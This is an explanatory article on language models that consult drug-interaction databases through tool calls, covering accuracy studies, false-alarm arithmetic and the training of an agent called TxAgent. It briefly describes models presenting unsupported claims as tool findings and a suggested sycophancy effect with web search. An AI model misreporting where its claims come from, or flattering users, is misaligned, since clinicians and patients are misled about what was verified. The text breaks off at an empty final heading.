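# Language models that consult drug databases, and how far their tool-verified answers can be trusted

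## Tool calls, drug interactions and interaction databases

Some language models can query outside software while they write and base their answers on the results. Many patients take several medicines at once, and some combinations are dangerous, so a clinician may want to ask a model whether a new prescription is safe to add. The model can answer from parametric memory, meaning what it can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. It can also send the drug names to an interaction database, a curated collection of drug pairs with severity ratings and advice, and base its answer on the reply. A tool-verified answer is one presented as based on such a lookup. It can still be wrong if the database's reply is wrong or the model misuses it.

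### One tool call from start to finish

A language model can only produce text, one word or piece of a word at a time, so it cannot open a database itself. Lambert's lecture on training such models, *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, describes how a model can use tools anyway. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and its inputs. A separate program, which Lambert calls the orchestrator, runs the request and adds the returned content, called the payload, to the text the model is working from. The model then continues writing.

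For example, a patient on simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, now needs the antibiotic clarithromycin, and the doctor asks a model whether the patient can take both. Before the doctor asks, the orchestrator has put a description of each available tool into the model's text. The description below is for a fictional tool and follows the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to outside software.

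```json
{
  "name": "check_interactions",
  "description": "Look up known interactions between two or more drugs.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "drugs": {
        "type": "array",
        "items": { "type": "string" },
        "description": "Generic drug names"
      }
    },
    "required": ["drugs"]
  }
}
```

To use the tool, the model writes its name and fills in the inputs:

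```json
{
  "name": "check_interactions",
  "arguments": { "drugs": ["clarithromycin", "simvastatin"] }
}
```

The orchestrator recognises this text as a tool call, wraps it in a message and sends it to the server that runs the database. Many production systems constrain the model's output to fit the schema, the part of the tool's description that sets out which inputs it accepts. This guarantees valid JSON, but the model can still enter the wrong drugs.

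The reply might look like the one below. Its fields resemble those on the product page of DrugBank, a commercial database (*Drug-Drug Interaction Checker API & Plugin*). Its medical content comes from Lupin Pharmaceuticals' current US label for simvastatin, *SIMVASTATIN tablets, for oral use* (2026).

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "structuredContent": {
    "interactions": [{
      "ingredient": "clarithromycin",
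      "affected_ingredient": "simvastatin",
      "severity": "major",
      "mechanism": "Strong CYP3A4 inhibition raises simvastatin exposure.",
      "consequence": "Myopathy and rhabdomyolysis.",
      "management": "Contraindicated. If clarithromycin is unavoidable, suspend simvastatin during the course."
    }],
    "total_results": 1
  },
  "isError": false
}
```

A real server should also send the same data as plain text. The orchestrator adds the payload to the model's text, and the model resumes. A good answer would be roughly this: the patient should not take the two together, because clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that clears simvastatin and so raises the risk of severe muscle damage. If only clarithromycin will do, the patient should stop simvastatin until the course is over.

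Everything in that answer has a counterpart in the payload. If the model then adds that azithromycin, a related antibiotic, would be a safer choice, this may well be good advice, but the payload contains nothing about azithromycin. The sentence came from the model's parametric memory, and on the doctor's screen it looks the same as the sentences backed by the payload. This can happen because the payload is just more text in the model's context. It influences what the model writes next, but nothing in the loop ensures that the answer matches it.

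The model may also make further calls, perhaps to look up the dose limits for a different statin. In Lambert's sample code, the loop runs until the model produces a response with no tool call. A model that works through rounds of reasoning, calls and results is an agent. TxAgent, a model trained to consult drug databases, runs the same loop with many more tools.

### How drugs interact

A drug-drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect or blood level of another. For example, clarithromycin raises the blood level of simvastatin by strongly inhibiting CYP3A4, the enzyme, found mainly in the liver and gut, that breaks simvastatin down. Too much simvastatin can injure muscle. The milder form of injury, myopathy, causes weakness or pain, and a muscle enzyme leaks into the blood. In the more severe form, rhabdomyolysis, so much muscle breaks down that it can damage the kidneys and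 occasionally cause death.

The risk of myopathy rises steeply with the dose. Lupin Pharmaceuticals' label reports that, among 24,747 trial patients followed for a median of four years, about 0.03% of those taking 20 mg a day developed myopathy, compared with 0.61% of those taking 80 mg, so four times the dose carried about twenty times the risk. Taking an enzyme inhibitor has much the same effect as raising the dose. Medsafe (2014), New Zealand's medicines regulator, reminded prescribers of the danger because life-threatening and fatal cases were still being reported.

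Blood levels can also fall. Some drugs speed up an enzyme, so the body clears the partner drug too fast for it to work. Doctors sometimes want an interaction. *A Minimum Representation of Potential Drug-Drug Interaction Knowledge and Evidence* (Banda, Beyan and colleagues, 2019) cites HIV treatments that include a low dose of ritonavir because it slows the breakdown of the other drugs.

Two drugs can also interact because their effects add up, even if neither changes the other's level. Simvastatin and daptomycin, another antibiotic, can each cause rhabdomyolysis, and taking them together may raise the risk further. Warfarin slows clotting, while common painkillers such as ibuprofen interfere with platelets and can cause stomach ulcers, so a patient who takes warfarin with one of them is more likely to bleed.

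Knowing the classes of two drugs may not be enough to tell whether they can be taken together. A query about clarithromycin and "a statin", for example, has no single correct answer because the advice depends on the statin. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service in England advises that patients on clarithromycin must stop simvastatin but can continue rosuvastatin or fluvastatin. It recommends caution with pravastatin. It advises avoiding atorvastatin if possible, and otherwise capping the dose at 20 mg a day.

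Banda and colleagues cite studies in which clinically important events linked to interacting drugs affected between 5.3% and 14.3% of hospital inpatients and led to as many as 231,000 emergency department visits a year in the United States. They also distinguish a potential interaction, which exists whenever a patient is exposed to both drugs, from an actual one, in which something observable happens to the patient. Databases record potential interactions. Banda and colleagues list the frequency of harm among patients exposed to both warfarin and painkillers as unknown, and they note that such figures are rarely available for any pair of drugs.

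### What an interaction database is

Medical libraries index more than 9,000 publications a year on drug interactions, up from about 6,000 in 2000. No clinician can read them all, so drug experts weigh the evidence and write a summary for each drug pair or class. Interaction databases collect these summaries. Lexidrug, Micromedex and First Databank are well-known commercial examples. DrugBank advertises more than 1.3 million interactions and accepts up to 40 drugs in one query. The US National Library of Medicine offered a public alternative through its RxNav service, but discontinued the interaction features on January 2, 2024.

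Each Lexidrug entry carries one of five ratings, which its publisher, Wolters Kluwer, defines by what the clinician should do:

| Rating | Action | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | No known interaction | The data have not shown that the drugs interact |
| B | No action needed | The drugs may interact, but there is little or no evidence of clinical concern |
| C | Monitor therapy | The interaction may matter; benefits usually outweigh risks, with a plan to watch for problems |
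| D | Consider therapy modification | The interaction may matter; the clinician has to weigh it for the individual patient and then act, for example by changing a dose or a drug |
| X | Avoid combination | Risks usually outweigh benefits |

An A rating means there is a lack of evidence for an interaction, which is weaker than evidence that the pair is safe. Each letter rating comes with a monograph containing advice on managing the patient, a discussion of the studies, and references. Many entries also list what Lexidrug calls dependencies, any of which can make an interaction worse or rule it out: kidney or liver function, smoking, genetic variants, and the form or dose of the drug. The fictional tool above accepts only drug names, so the database behind it could not apply any of them.

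In the United States, a drug label is the full prescribing information for one product, supplied by the manufacturer, with interactions as one section among many. Checking a pair of drugs means reading two labels, and labels often describe a class by giving examples. Lupin's label names "select macrolide antibiotics" and lists erythromycin and clarithromycin as examples, so it is unclear whether other macrolides belong to the group. Database editors, who use labels as one of their sources, have to resolve such questions drug by drug.

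Unlike an edited interaction database, a web search returns whatever pages match the query, from regulators, hospitals, shops and forums alike. The results share no rating scale and don't show which drug pairs someone has reviewed. But databases also differ from one another in coverage and accuracy, as Banda and colleagues point out.

### The Model Context Protocol

Developers used to write a separate connection for every combination of model and database. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces these with one shared format. The owner of a database sets up an MCP server, a program that exposes the database's functions as tools. Software on the model's side requests the server's list of tools and passes their descriptions to the model. When the model picks a tool, this software sends the call and brings back the result. Wolters Kluwer's *Exploring MCP* (2026), written for health technology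 companies, notes that MCP is neither an AI model nor a database.

Anthropic introduced the MCP standard in late 2024. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports more than 10,000 active public servers a year later, when the company gave MCP to a fund under the Linux Foundation. The release announcement for the July 2026 version puts downloads of the main developer kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Drug databases have begun to adopt MCP. In February 2026, Wolters Kluwer opened an MCP server for Medi-Span, another of its drug databases, to selected developers (Wolters Kluwer, 2026).

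Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server should report a tool failure, such as one caused by an invalid input, by returning a result with `isError` set to true and a message the model can use to try again. Software on the model's side should validate results before passing them to the model, and a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. This validation mostly checks form, so a correctly formatted result with the wrong severity rating passes. Servers can also log each request and reply, which Wolters Kluwer promotes as an audit trail. Such a log would show what the model asked and received, but not whether its answer followed from what it received.

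### History

Tool use in its present form goes back to two papers. ReAct, which Yao and colleagues posted in October 2022, had a model alternate between written reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text. Lambert recounts that researchers had mostly studied the two separately until then. Toolformer, by Schick and colleagues in 2023, trained a model to use tools by learning from its own attempts. The researchers prompted the model to insert possible calls into ordinary text, ran them, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the text with those calls included. The model had only a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a question-answering system and two search engines.

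Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025) applied the ReAct approach to medicine in *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*. They described each tool to GPT-4 in words and did not train the model further. On 127 questions about estimating cardiovascular risk (not drug interactions), the system with tools answered 126 correctly, while GPT-4 alone answered 56 correctly. The gap slightly overstates the tools' benefit, because 30 of the questions required a calculation that GPT-4 alone had no means to run. The researchers also added a "source" view that shows users which tool the model called and with what input.

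### Where an answer can go wrong

There are six steps between the doctor's question and the model's answer. An error at any step can cause a missed interaction or a false alarm, which is a reported interaction that does not exist or does not matter clinically. Small error rates add up. If each step were correct 98% of the time, independently of the others, all six would be correct for about 89% of answers.

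1. Deciding to look. The model may answer from memory without making a call. For a pair as well documented as clarithromycin and simvastatin this may do no harm. For a drug approved after the model's training data ends, memory has nothing to offer.

2. Choosing the tool. An agent with both a web search and an interaction database might pick the search and land on a page about statins in general, where the advice for atorvastatin sits a few lines from the advice for simvastatin.

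3. Naming the drugs. A person using Lexidrug types two letters and picks from a list of suggestions. A model that writes JSON has no such list unless the tool's developers supply one, and it may send a brand name, a misspelling or an incomplete medication list.

4. The database's content. The entry may be missing, out of date or wrong. DrugBank's own product page has an example. Its sample payload for acetaminophen and warfarin contains advice to avoid warfarin doses of 4,000 mg a day or more. People take warfarin in doses of a few milligrams; the 4,000 mg figure belongs to acetaminophen, as another field of the same payload makes clear. A second display on the page attributes the interaction to faster breakdown of warfarin, which would weaken the drug, while the payload describes a higher risk of bleeding.

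5. Reading the reply. Forty drugs make 780 pairs, and a long payload can bury the one entry that matters or overflow the space available to the model. The model may also take an empty reply as proof of safety when the database merely failed to recognise a name.

6. Stating the conclusion. The model may have the right entry in front of it and still soften "contraindicated" to "use with caution", or leave out the instruction to suspend simvastatin. It may also state as fact a finding that the tool never supplied, which is fabrication. The remark about azithromycin would cross that line if the model credited it to the database.

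## Interaction checking from memory and with a lookup

A model that skips the lookup has to answer from parametric memory, and how much accuracy it loses depends on how well it already knows drug interactions. Researchers test this knowledge by giving models lists of medicines, without tools, and comparing the answers with Lexidrug, a similar database or a panel of experts. Sensitivity is the share of real interactions that the model reports, and specificity is the share of harmless combinations that it does not flag. Some studies measure only sensitivity, and a model can score well on that by warning about almost every combination.

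### Answers from memory

Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, built a test of 750 scenarios with ratings from Lexidrug. Three board-certified clinical pharmacists reviewed every scenario and settled disagreements by consensus. Older test material had no such review. The DDI Corpus, a large collection used to train and evaluate models, lists warfarin and Coumadin as having no relation, although Coumadin is a brand name for warfarin.

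The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's LLaMA3-70B and Google's medical model MedGemma-27B. They asked each question nine times because a language model's answer can change from one run to the next. They also shuffled the answer options so that a habit of picking option A would not be mistaken for knowledge.

Each of the three tasks had 250 scenarios. In the two-drug task, the model was given a pair of drugs with a proposed Lexidrug rating and had to classify the rating as correct or incorrect. Half of the ratings were wrong. In the three-drug task, it had to pick which of two drugs interacts with a third. In the third task, it had to identify the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs. Four drugs make 6 pairs and six drugs make 15, so a random guess would be right between 7% and 17% of the time.

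| Task | GPT-4o-mini | MedGemma-27B | LLaMA3-70B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the rating of a pair | 61.0% | 50.1% | 59.8% | 50% |
| Pick the drug that interacts with a third | 86.6% | 84.9% | 81.5% | 50% |
| Find the pair among four to six drugs | 71.3% | 80.0% | 68.6% | 7–17% |

The models often knew that two drugs interact but not how serious the interaction is. On the ratings, MedGemma-27B did no better than a coin. That is a real weakness, because the doctor's next step depends on the rating. (One entry in the table needs caution. The published confidence interval for LLaMA3-70B in the three-drug task runs from 93.2% to 98.4% and does not contain the 81.5% estimate, so at least one of these figures is wrong.)

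The answers were also unstable. In the two-drug task, the models were right in all nine runs on only 31% to 43% of the questions. A doctor who asks once cannot tell whether the model would give the same answer again. For the other two tasks, the published self-consistency scores are almost identical to the accuracy figures, so they add no separate evidence about stability.

When a list of four to six drugs contained a hidden pair rated X, meaning "avoid combination", the models failed to name the pair in about 20% to 26% of cases according to the paper's detailed results, or 24% to 30% according to its discussion. The models did worst on C-rated pairs, which call for monitoring, and failed on 26% to 42% of them. The interactions they missed included enoxaparin with alteplase, which together raise the risk of bleeding, and phenytoin with apixaban, where the epilepsy drug makes the blood thinner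 less effective. Real lists are often longer, averaging 4 to 7 medicines for outpatients and 7 to 15 for inpatients according to Blotske and colleagues.

Every list in the two longer tasks contained exactly one interaction, and the model was prompted to find it. The results therefore don't show how often a model would report an interaction in a list that has none.

### Newer models and false alarms

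The three models in that test are now old, and GPT-5 looks much better at first sight. Lee, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, gave its free version 40 invented cases of patients about to have surgery, twice each. In 76 of the 80 responses (95%), the model identified every interaction that Lexicomp, the former name of Lexidrug, rates C or higher, and gave suitable advice. In one of the other four, it left out the effect of the antidepressant fluoxetine on the breakdown of methadone. Each of the four failures occurred in only one of the case's two runs, so GPT-5 was not fully consistent either. Every case again contained an interaction, and the researchers state that they could not measure false alarms.

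*Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons* (2025) did include harmless cases among its 500 simulated patients, who had a wisdom tooth removed while taking long-term medicines for other conditions. The published figures imply that about 50 of the 500 cases had an interaction rated D or X, which requires the clinician to act. None of the five models had access to an interaction database. Three experienced oral surgeons set the reference answers and could consult databases when unsure.

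GPT-5 caught 98% of the cases that required action, but it also raised an alarm in 43% of the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught all the cases that required action and raised an alarm in 58% of the others. DeepSeek-Chat never raised a false alarm, but it missed 82% of the cases that required action. It still had the highest overall accuracy of the five models, at 91.8%. A program that never raised an alarm would have scored 90%, because only about one case in ten required action. For the four models other than DeepSeek-Chat, only 16% to 20% of alarms were correct.

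*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result using real patients' medication lists. The study covered 101 intensive-care patients in a Turkish hospital, with a median of eight medicines each. The researchers asked GPT-5 to report only interactions rated D or X and compared its alerts with UpToDate's interaction checker, which uses the same letters. GPT-5 produced 726 alerts, about seven per patient. UpToDate rated only 80 of them (11%) as D or X. It rated 262 as C and 35 as B, and listed no interaction for the remaining 349. GPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate rated D.

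Some of those alerts may have been more reasonable than the count suggests, because the researchers did not count deliberate combinations, such as two or three blood pressure drugs, as interactions, and GPT-5 was not told to exclude them. The patient-level figures are harder to use. The published sensitivity of 69.8% measures agreement on whether an interaction is D or X, so it is a poor measure of detection. The reported median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient cannot be right if, as the paper also reports, 84 of the 101 patients had at least one.

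Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 83 studies and found that in those on interactions and safety signals, high sensitivity again often came with low specificity. Lee and colleagues cite an exception, a study of hospital patients in which the older ChatGPT-3.5 had a specificity above 95% but found only 6% to 16% of the interactions. DeepSeek-Chat also erred toward missing interactions. A clinic that switches models may therefore go from too many warnings to too few, with nothing on the screen to show the change.

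### Tests of more recent models

Tests of the latest models are few and small. *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality* (Isleyen and Aydemir, 2026) compared ChatGPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet on 36 questions. Drug interactions were one of five topics, so about seven questions covered them if the topics were equally represented.

The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on a related task, judging whether a response about medicines is safe. It scores them by F1, which combines sensitivity and precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and has a maximum of 100. They scored 57.2, 50.7 and 47.8 respectively on one set of cases, and 66.7, 62.6 and 58.3 on another. The scoring is strict, because a response counts as unsafe whenever there is too little information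 to show that it is safe. F1 also does not show whether a model lost points through misses or through false alarms. Still, these scores give no reason to think that newer models can do without a reference source.

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines why models over-warn. It contains 5,001 invented prescriptions for 87 common medicines, each with a patient profile of 20 fields such as allergies, kidney function and current medicines. The model must decide whether each prescription is safe for that patient. Interactions are one of 17 kinds of risk, and about half of the safe cases were designed to look risky.

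Without further training, Llama-3.3-70B caught 88% of the unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagged 33% of the safe ones. A small version of MedGemma caught 92% and wrongly flagged 39%. Removing the patient's profile barely changed the verdicts of models that had no further training. These models differed mainly in how often they flagged prescriptions, and made little use of the facts that distinguish unsafe prescriptions from safe ones.

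Khosravi and colleagues trained models to write out a check of each risk, with evidence from the profile, before giving a verdict. After this training, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, caught 96% of unsafe prescriptions, up from 83%, and its false alarms fell from 15% to 7%. This final test used only medicines kept out of the training. So training can make a model both more sensitive and more specific without a lookup, at least on tidy, invented profiles. False alarms remained a problem on data from real patients.

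### How false alarms add up

A model can be right about most pairs and still give mostly wrong alerts. Suppose a patient takes eight medicines, which make 28 pairs, and two of those pairs interact. The model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. On average, it produces

- 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 true alerts
- 26 × 0.10 = 2.6 false alerts

The doctor sees four or five alerts, and more than half of them are false because harmless pairs outnumber real interactions 13 to 1. Even a small error rate on the harmless pairs produces more alerts than the real interactions do.

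Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, because it would add only 0.1 true alerts per patient. Raising the specificity from 90% to 99% would cut false alerts to 0.26 per patient, and 88% of all alerts would then be true. At 90% specificity, the chance of no false alerts among the 26 harmless pairs is only about 6% (0.9^26, assuming independent errors).

Patients in the intensive-care study had roughly 33 drug pairs each, estimated from the average number of medicines and its spread. If each alert concerned one pair, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about one in five of the pairs that UpToDate did not rate D or X, a specificity of around 80%. Across so many pairs, that meant more than six unwarranted alerts per patient.

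False alarms also do harm. A doctor may stop a medicine the patient needs or order unnecessary monitoring, and clinicians who see too many alerts begin to ignore them.

### Adding a web search

In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues measured how access to web search changes GPT-4o's answers about drug interactions. In the summer of 2025, they gave the model 83 lists of three to six medicines, with doses and instructions. Each list contained one interaction or none, according to Lexicomp. The model had to name the two interacting drugs or answer "No interaction". For each list, it answered five times from memory and five times with the option of one web search.

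The average share of correct answers rose from 54.7% to 69.2%, but results differed between lists with an interaction and lists without one. The table shows the number of lists for which all five answers were correct.

| Interaction in the list | Number of lists | All correct from memory | All correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (monitor therapy) | 30 | 7 | 19 |
| D (consider therapy modification) | 23 | 10 | 20 |
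| X (avoid combination) | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| None | 24 | 15 | 2 |

Search helped most with C-rated interactions, which were also the hardest for the models in the earlier test to recall. From memory, GPT-4o got 20 of these 30 lists wrong in every run, and with search that number fell to 5. A greater readiness to warn can't fully explain the gain, because the model had to name the right two drugs out of as many as 15 possible pairs.

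On lists without an interaction, the median share of correct answers was 100% from memory and 40% with search. GPT-4o reported a non-existent interaction in all five runs for 9 of the 24 lists when it used search, compared with 1 list when it answered from memory.

Whether search improves the results therefore depends on how many of the drug lists contain an interaction. In this test, 71% did. Based on the counts in the table, search would give fully correct results more often than memory only if at least about 56% of the lists contained one. In a clinic where most lists contain no interaction, GPT-4o would have been fully correct more often from memory, but it would also have missed more of the real interactions.

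### Why search invites false alarms

Henry and colleagues suggest that the model was sycophantic, giving the answer the user seemed to want. Asking for "the two interacting drugs" does encourage the model to name a pair. But GPT-4o usually recognised the harmless lists when it was asked the same question without search, so the wording alone cannot explain the drop.

The web itself is a more likely cause. People write pages about drugs that interact or might interact, but few write that two drugs don't. A search for two drug names and "interaction" therefore tends to return warnings, however weak the evidence. Without Lexidrug's ratings, nothing marks a pair as having no known interaction, and a theoretical effect and a dangerous one may both read as "these drugs interact". A list of six medicines contains 15 pairs, any of which could turn up a warning.

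This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers do not report which pages the model found. They also used a different version of GPT-4o for the search runs, one OpenAI offered specifically for searching, so some of the change may come from that version and not from the search results. A cleaner experiment would test one model on the same lists with no search results, with web pages, and with entries from an interaction database.

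### Looking up a curated database

Hospitals already have software that checks drug interactions without a language model. These rule-based checkers look up every pair of drugs on a medication list in a database. As Blotske and colleagues point out, such a checker finds every interaction that its database lists, as long as the query is right. A longer medication list does not make it miss entries, and it gives the same answer each time it checks the same list.

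This perfect score is partly circular because Lexidrug supplied the ratings for the test, and a checker running on Lexidrug could not have disagreed with them. The score also assumes clean input. According to *MixRx* (2026), lookup tables are fully accurate only with perfect inputs, and emergency staff often write abbreviations or hospital slang that a table may not contain.

A language model can help with such inputs and use the database to check whether two drugs interact. It then has to send the right names and report the result accurately. If the database lists the pair, the model doesn't need to recall the interaction or its rating, a task the models without tools did badly.

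A curated database can still cause false alarms, because a real interaction may not matter for a particular patient. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule-based checker with a system that combines a language model and a drug database. The comparison used real hospital prescriptions and covered doses and allergies as well as interactions. About half of the rule-based checker's alerts were false, compared with about a quarter of the combined system's.

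The system divides the work between the model and ordinary software. The model first splits the prescription into separate checks. Fixed rules then turn each check into a database query, so the model cannot invent database fields. For dosing rules and other numerical limits, a further step discards entries that do not fit the patient, such as those for a different age group or level of kidney function. The model writes its report from the remaining entries and lists any missing patient information it needs. The lower rate of false alerts is evidence for the design as a whole, but the comparison cannot isolate the model's contribution.

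Kim and colleagues also conclude that giving models a knowledge source made them more reliable in some evaluations. However, none of the interaction studies described here tested one model on the same lists with and without a curated interaction database. TxAgent's developers ran a related test, in which a language model took the place of the agent's tools.

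## How a model is trained to consult drug databases

TxAgent, the agent in that test, is a small language model that answers questions about medicines by querying public databases. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (*TxAgent*, 2025) built it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They published the code, the trained model and outlines of their prompts, so outsiders can follow almost every stage of the training.

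### The tools

TxAgent has 211 tools, together called ToolUniverse, that draw mainly on three public sources. OpenFDA, the data service of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), supplies the labels of more than 67,000 marketed drugs. Open Targets links diseases, drugs and the proteins that drugs act on. The Human Phenotype Ontology, from the Monarch Initiative, links diseases to their signs and symptoms.

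None of these is a curated interaction database. When TxAgent looks up a drug's interactions, it receives label text without severity ratings and has to infer whether a warning about a drug class covers the patient's drug.

GPT-4o drafted the tools from the databases' technical documentation, and human experts checked those that passed an automatic test. Each tool has a description and a mapping rule, which turns a call into a database query. The rule for one dosage tool searches both brand and generic names, so a call can use either "Prozac" or "fluoxetine".

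### Finding a tool and ending the search

Descriptions of all 211 tools would take up too much of the text that TxAgent can process at once, so it requests tools as it needs them. It writes a short description of the tool it needs, and a separate model, ToolRAG, converts this description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. ToolRAG then returns the tools whose descriptions have the most similar embeddings, and TxAgent picks from these.

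In each round, TxAgent writes a thought about what information is still missing, followed by one or more tool calls. In one published example, the patient is a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. TxAgent had found a candidate drug, Duvyzat, and had to check whether children can take it. It called a tool that finds drug names from a description of their use in children, but the tool returned nothing relevant. It then searched for other tools and found one that takes a drug's name and returns the label's advice on children.

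Once TxAgent has enough information, it writes a final-answer marker, the answer, and a call to a tool named Finish, which ends the loop without looking anything up.

TxAgent can also replace a long payload with its own summary. This leaves room for more rounds, but later steps then depend on the summary, which may omit a qualifying word.

### Making the training data

Gao and colleagues needed tens of thousands of worked examples to train the model, too many to write by hand, so they had GPT-4o generate them.

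The researchers first generated questions in three ways. In the first, software picked a drug at random and extracted one section of its label, and GPT-4o used that text to write a question, an answer and an explanation. In the second, GPT-4o compared the labels of several drugs for the same disease and invented a patient for whom only one was suitable. In the third, questions came from chains of tools in which each tool's output is the next one's input. GPT-4o then checked the questions, and the researchers dropped any that the source text could not answer.

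Two copies of GPT-4o then produced the traces, which record every thought, tool call and result leading to an answer. One copy, the solver, worked through each question with the real tools. The other, the helper, could see the correct answer and its explanation. It gave the solver a hint for each step but was told never to reveal the answer. If the solver reached a wrong answer, it deleted that step and continued.

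Finally, the researchers filtered the traces. They discarded a trace if

- the final answer or the reasoning was wrong
- a call used the wrong tool or had invalid inputs
- a call contained a made-up name, or a database identifier that had not appeared earlier in the trace
- the answer came from general knowledge and not from the tools
- the solver repeated a thought or a call.

The resulting dataset has 85,340 traces, one for each question, with 177,626 steps and 281,695 tool calls in total. Most traces must be short, since they average about two steps and three calls.

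The researchers then cut the traces into single steps. The input of each training sample contains the question, the available tools and all the previous steps. The output is the next thought and its tool calls or, at the last step, the answer. The researchers also gave each tool 20 reworded names and descriptions, added irrelevant tools to the lists and shuffled their order to stop the model from memorising particular tools. The dataset has 378,027 samples.

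During training, the model's weights change so as to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_t is a token, meaning a word or piece of a word, and p is the probability the model gives it after reading everything before it. The sum covers only the tokens in the output. The database's replies are part of the input, so the model earns nothing by predicting them. Without this restriction, training would also reward the model for guessing what a database will return, which is poor practice for a system that should wait for the reply.

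The training itself was cheap. It took about ten GPU-days in total on four Nvidia H100 chips.

### What imitation teaches and what it leaves out

Training a model to reproduce worked examples is called supervised fine-tuning. Two experiments with DrugPC, the researchers' test of 3,168 questions about drug labels, indicate which parts of the examples matter. TxAgent answers 93.8% of these questions correctly when it can see the answer options. It scored 71.5% when trained on the tool calls without the written thoughts, and 71.6% when trained only on samples with at most one reasoning step. The model therefore benefits substantially from seeing how one result leads to the next call.

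The model does not learn when a call is unnecessary, because the dataset has no examples in which the right decision is to answer directly. The solver's instructions forbade answers from general knowledge, and the filter removed any that it gave anyway. Excluding these answers is sensible for drug safety, since a needless lookup usually does little harm and skipping a necessary one may do a lot.

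Every trace in the dataset ends with the correct answer. In some, a tool returned nothing useful, but the solver always found the answer another way. A model trained to imitate these traces therefore gets no examples in which the databases lack the answer and the right response is to tell the doctor so.

The helper's hints cause a subtler problem because they are left out of the training samples. Suppose the question is whether a patient on simvastatin can take clarithromycin. The helper might use the fact that the answer depends on the enzyme CYP3A4 to suggest checking which enzyme breaks down simvastatin. The solver makes that call, and the model learns to imitate the search without learning why it was the right one. When the model has to choose its own calls, it may search for the wrong information with just as much confidence.

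The loss also weights every token equally. It penalizes a wrong drug name in a call no more than an equally improbable word in a thought, although only the wrong name sends the query to the wrong drug label. Reinforcement learning can address some of these gaps by scoring the model's own complete attempts.

### The fluoxetine and mavorixafor trace

One published trace concerns a drug interaction. A patient takes fluoxetine (Prozac) for depression and may need mavorixafor (Xolremdi), which treats WHIM syndrome, a rare immune disorder. TxAgent searched for suitable tools, then requested the indications and contraindications of mavorixafor, and then the interactions of fluoxetine. It concluded that the two drugs are not suitable together.

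Gao and colleagues describe the trace in prose and do not print the full payloads, but readers can still tell from their description most of what the tools returned and what the model added.

| Statement | Origin |
|---|---|
| Mavorixafor treats WHIM syndrome | Tool |
| Mavorixafor is contraindicated with drugs that depend on the enzyme CYP2D6 for clearance | Tool |
| CYP2D6 breaks down fluoxetine, and fluoxetine inhibits CYP2D6 | Tool |
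| Mavorixafor inhibits CYP2D6 | Unclear; the label confirms it, but in its interaction section, which TxAgent apparently did not request |
| The contraindication applies to fluoxetine | Inference |
| Fluoxetine levels would rise and might cause harm | Inference |
| Together, the drugs could raise the levels of other medicines that CYP2D6 clears | Inference |

The answer depends on the fifth row, which is less secure than it looks. According to FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for mavorixafor, the contraindication covers drugs that are "highly dependent" on CYP2D6. Gao and colleagues omit the word "highly" from their account of the trace. CYP2D6 breaks down fluoxetine, but this does not show that fluoxetine is highly dependent on it, and the US label names no drugs that are. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives dextromethorphan, codeine and tramadol as examples in its product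 information.

FDA also publishes a table of drugs that interact through such enzymes. It lists fluoxetine as a strong inhibitor of CYP2D6, but not as a drug whose levels at least double when another drug blocks that enzyme. The table is not exhaustive, so fluoxetine could still be such a drug. Some patient information on mavorixafor names fluoxetine as a drug to avoid, and TxAgent's advice may well be right.

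The size of the effect is hard to predict from the mechanism. Encyclopedia's *Fluoxetine-Mediated CYP2D6 Inhibition* (2021) explains that several enzymes break down fluoxetine and that CYP2D6 converts it into another active substance, norfluoxetine. Blocking CYP2D6 might raise fluoxetine levels and lower norfluoxetine levels. Fluoxetine also inhibits CYP2D6, so there may be less enzyme activity left for mavorixafor to block.

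People have drawn wrong conclusions about fluoxetine from enzyme data before. NEJM Journal Watch summarises an experiment in which fluoxetine strongly inhibited the enzyme CYP3A4 in the laboratory. But ten healthy volunteers who took fluoxetine for about two weeks still cleared midazolam, which CYP3A4 breaks down, as fast as before.

The mavorixafor label separately warns that the drug can disturb the heart's rhythm by prolonging the QT interval. It advises an electrocardiogram when a patient takes another drug known to do the same. The trace, as described, doesn't include a check of whether fluoxetine is such a drug.

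In their discussion, Gao and colleagues reverse the interaction, writing that fluoxetine alters the breakdown of mavorixafor. In the trace, mavorixafor slows the breakdown of fluoxetine. The label's interaction section supports the trace. It lists CYP3A4 and a transport protein, P-gp, as the routes by which other drugs change mavorixafor levels, and mentions CYP2D6 only as an enzyme that mavorixafor inhibits. The mistake is a human one, but a doctor who acted on the discussion's version would monitor the level of the wrong drug.

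### Results against other models

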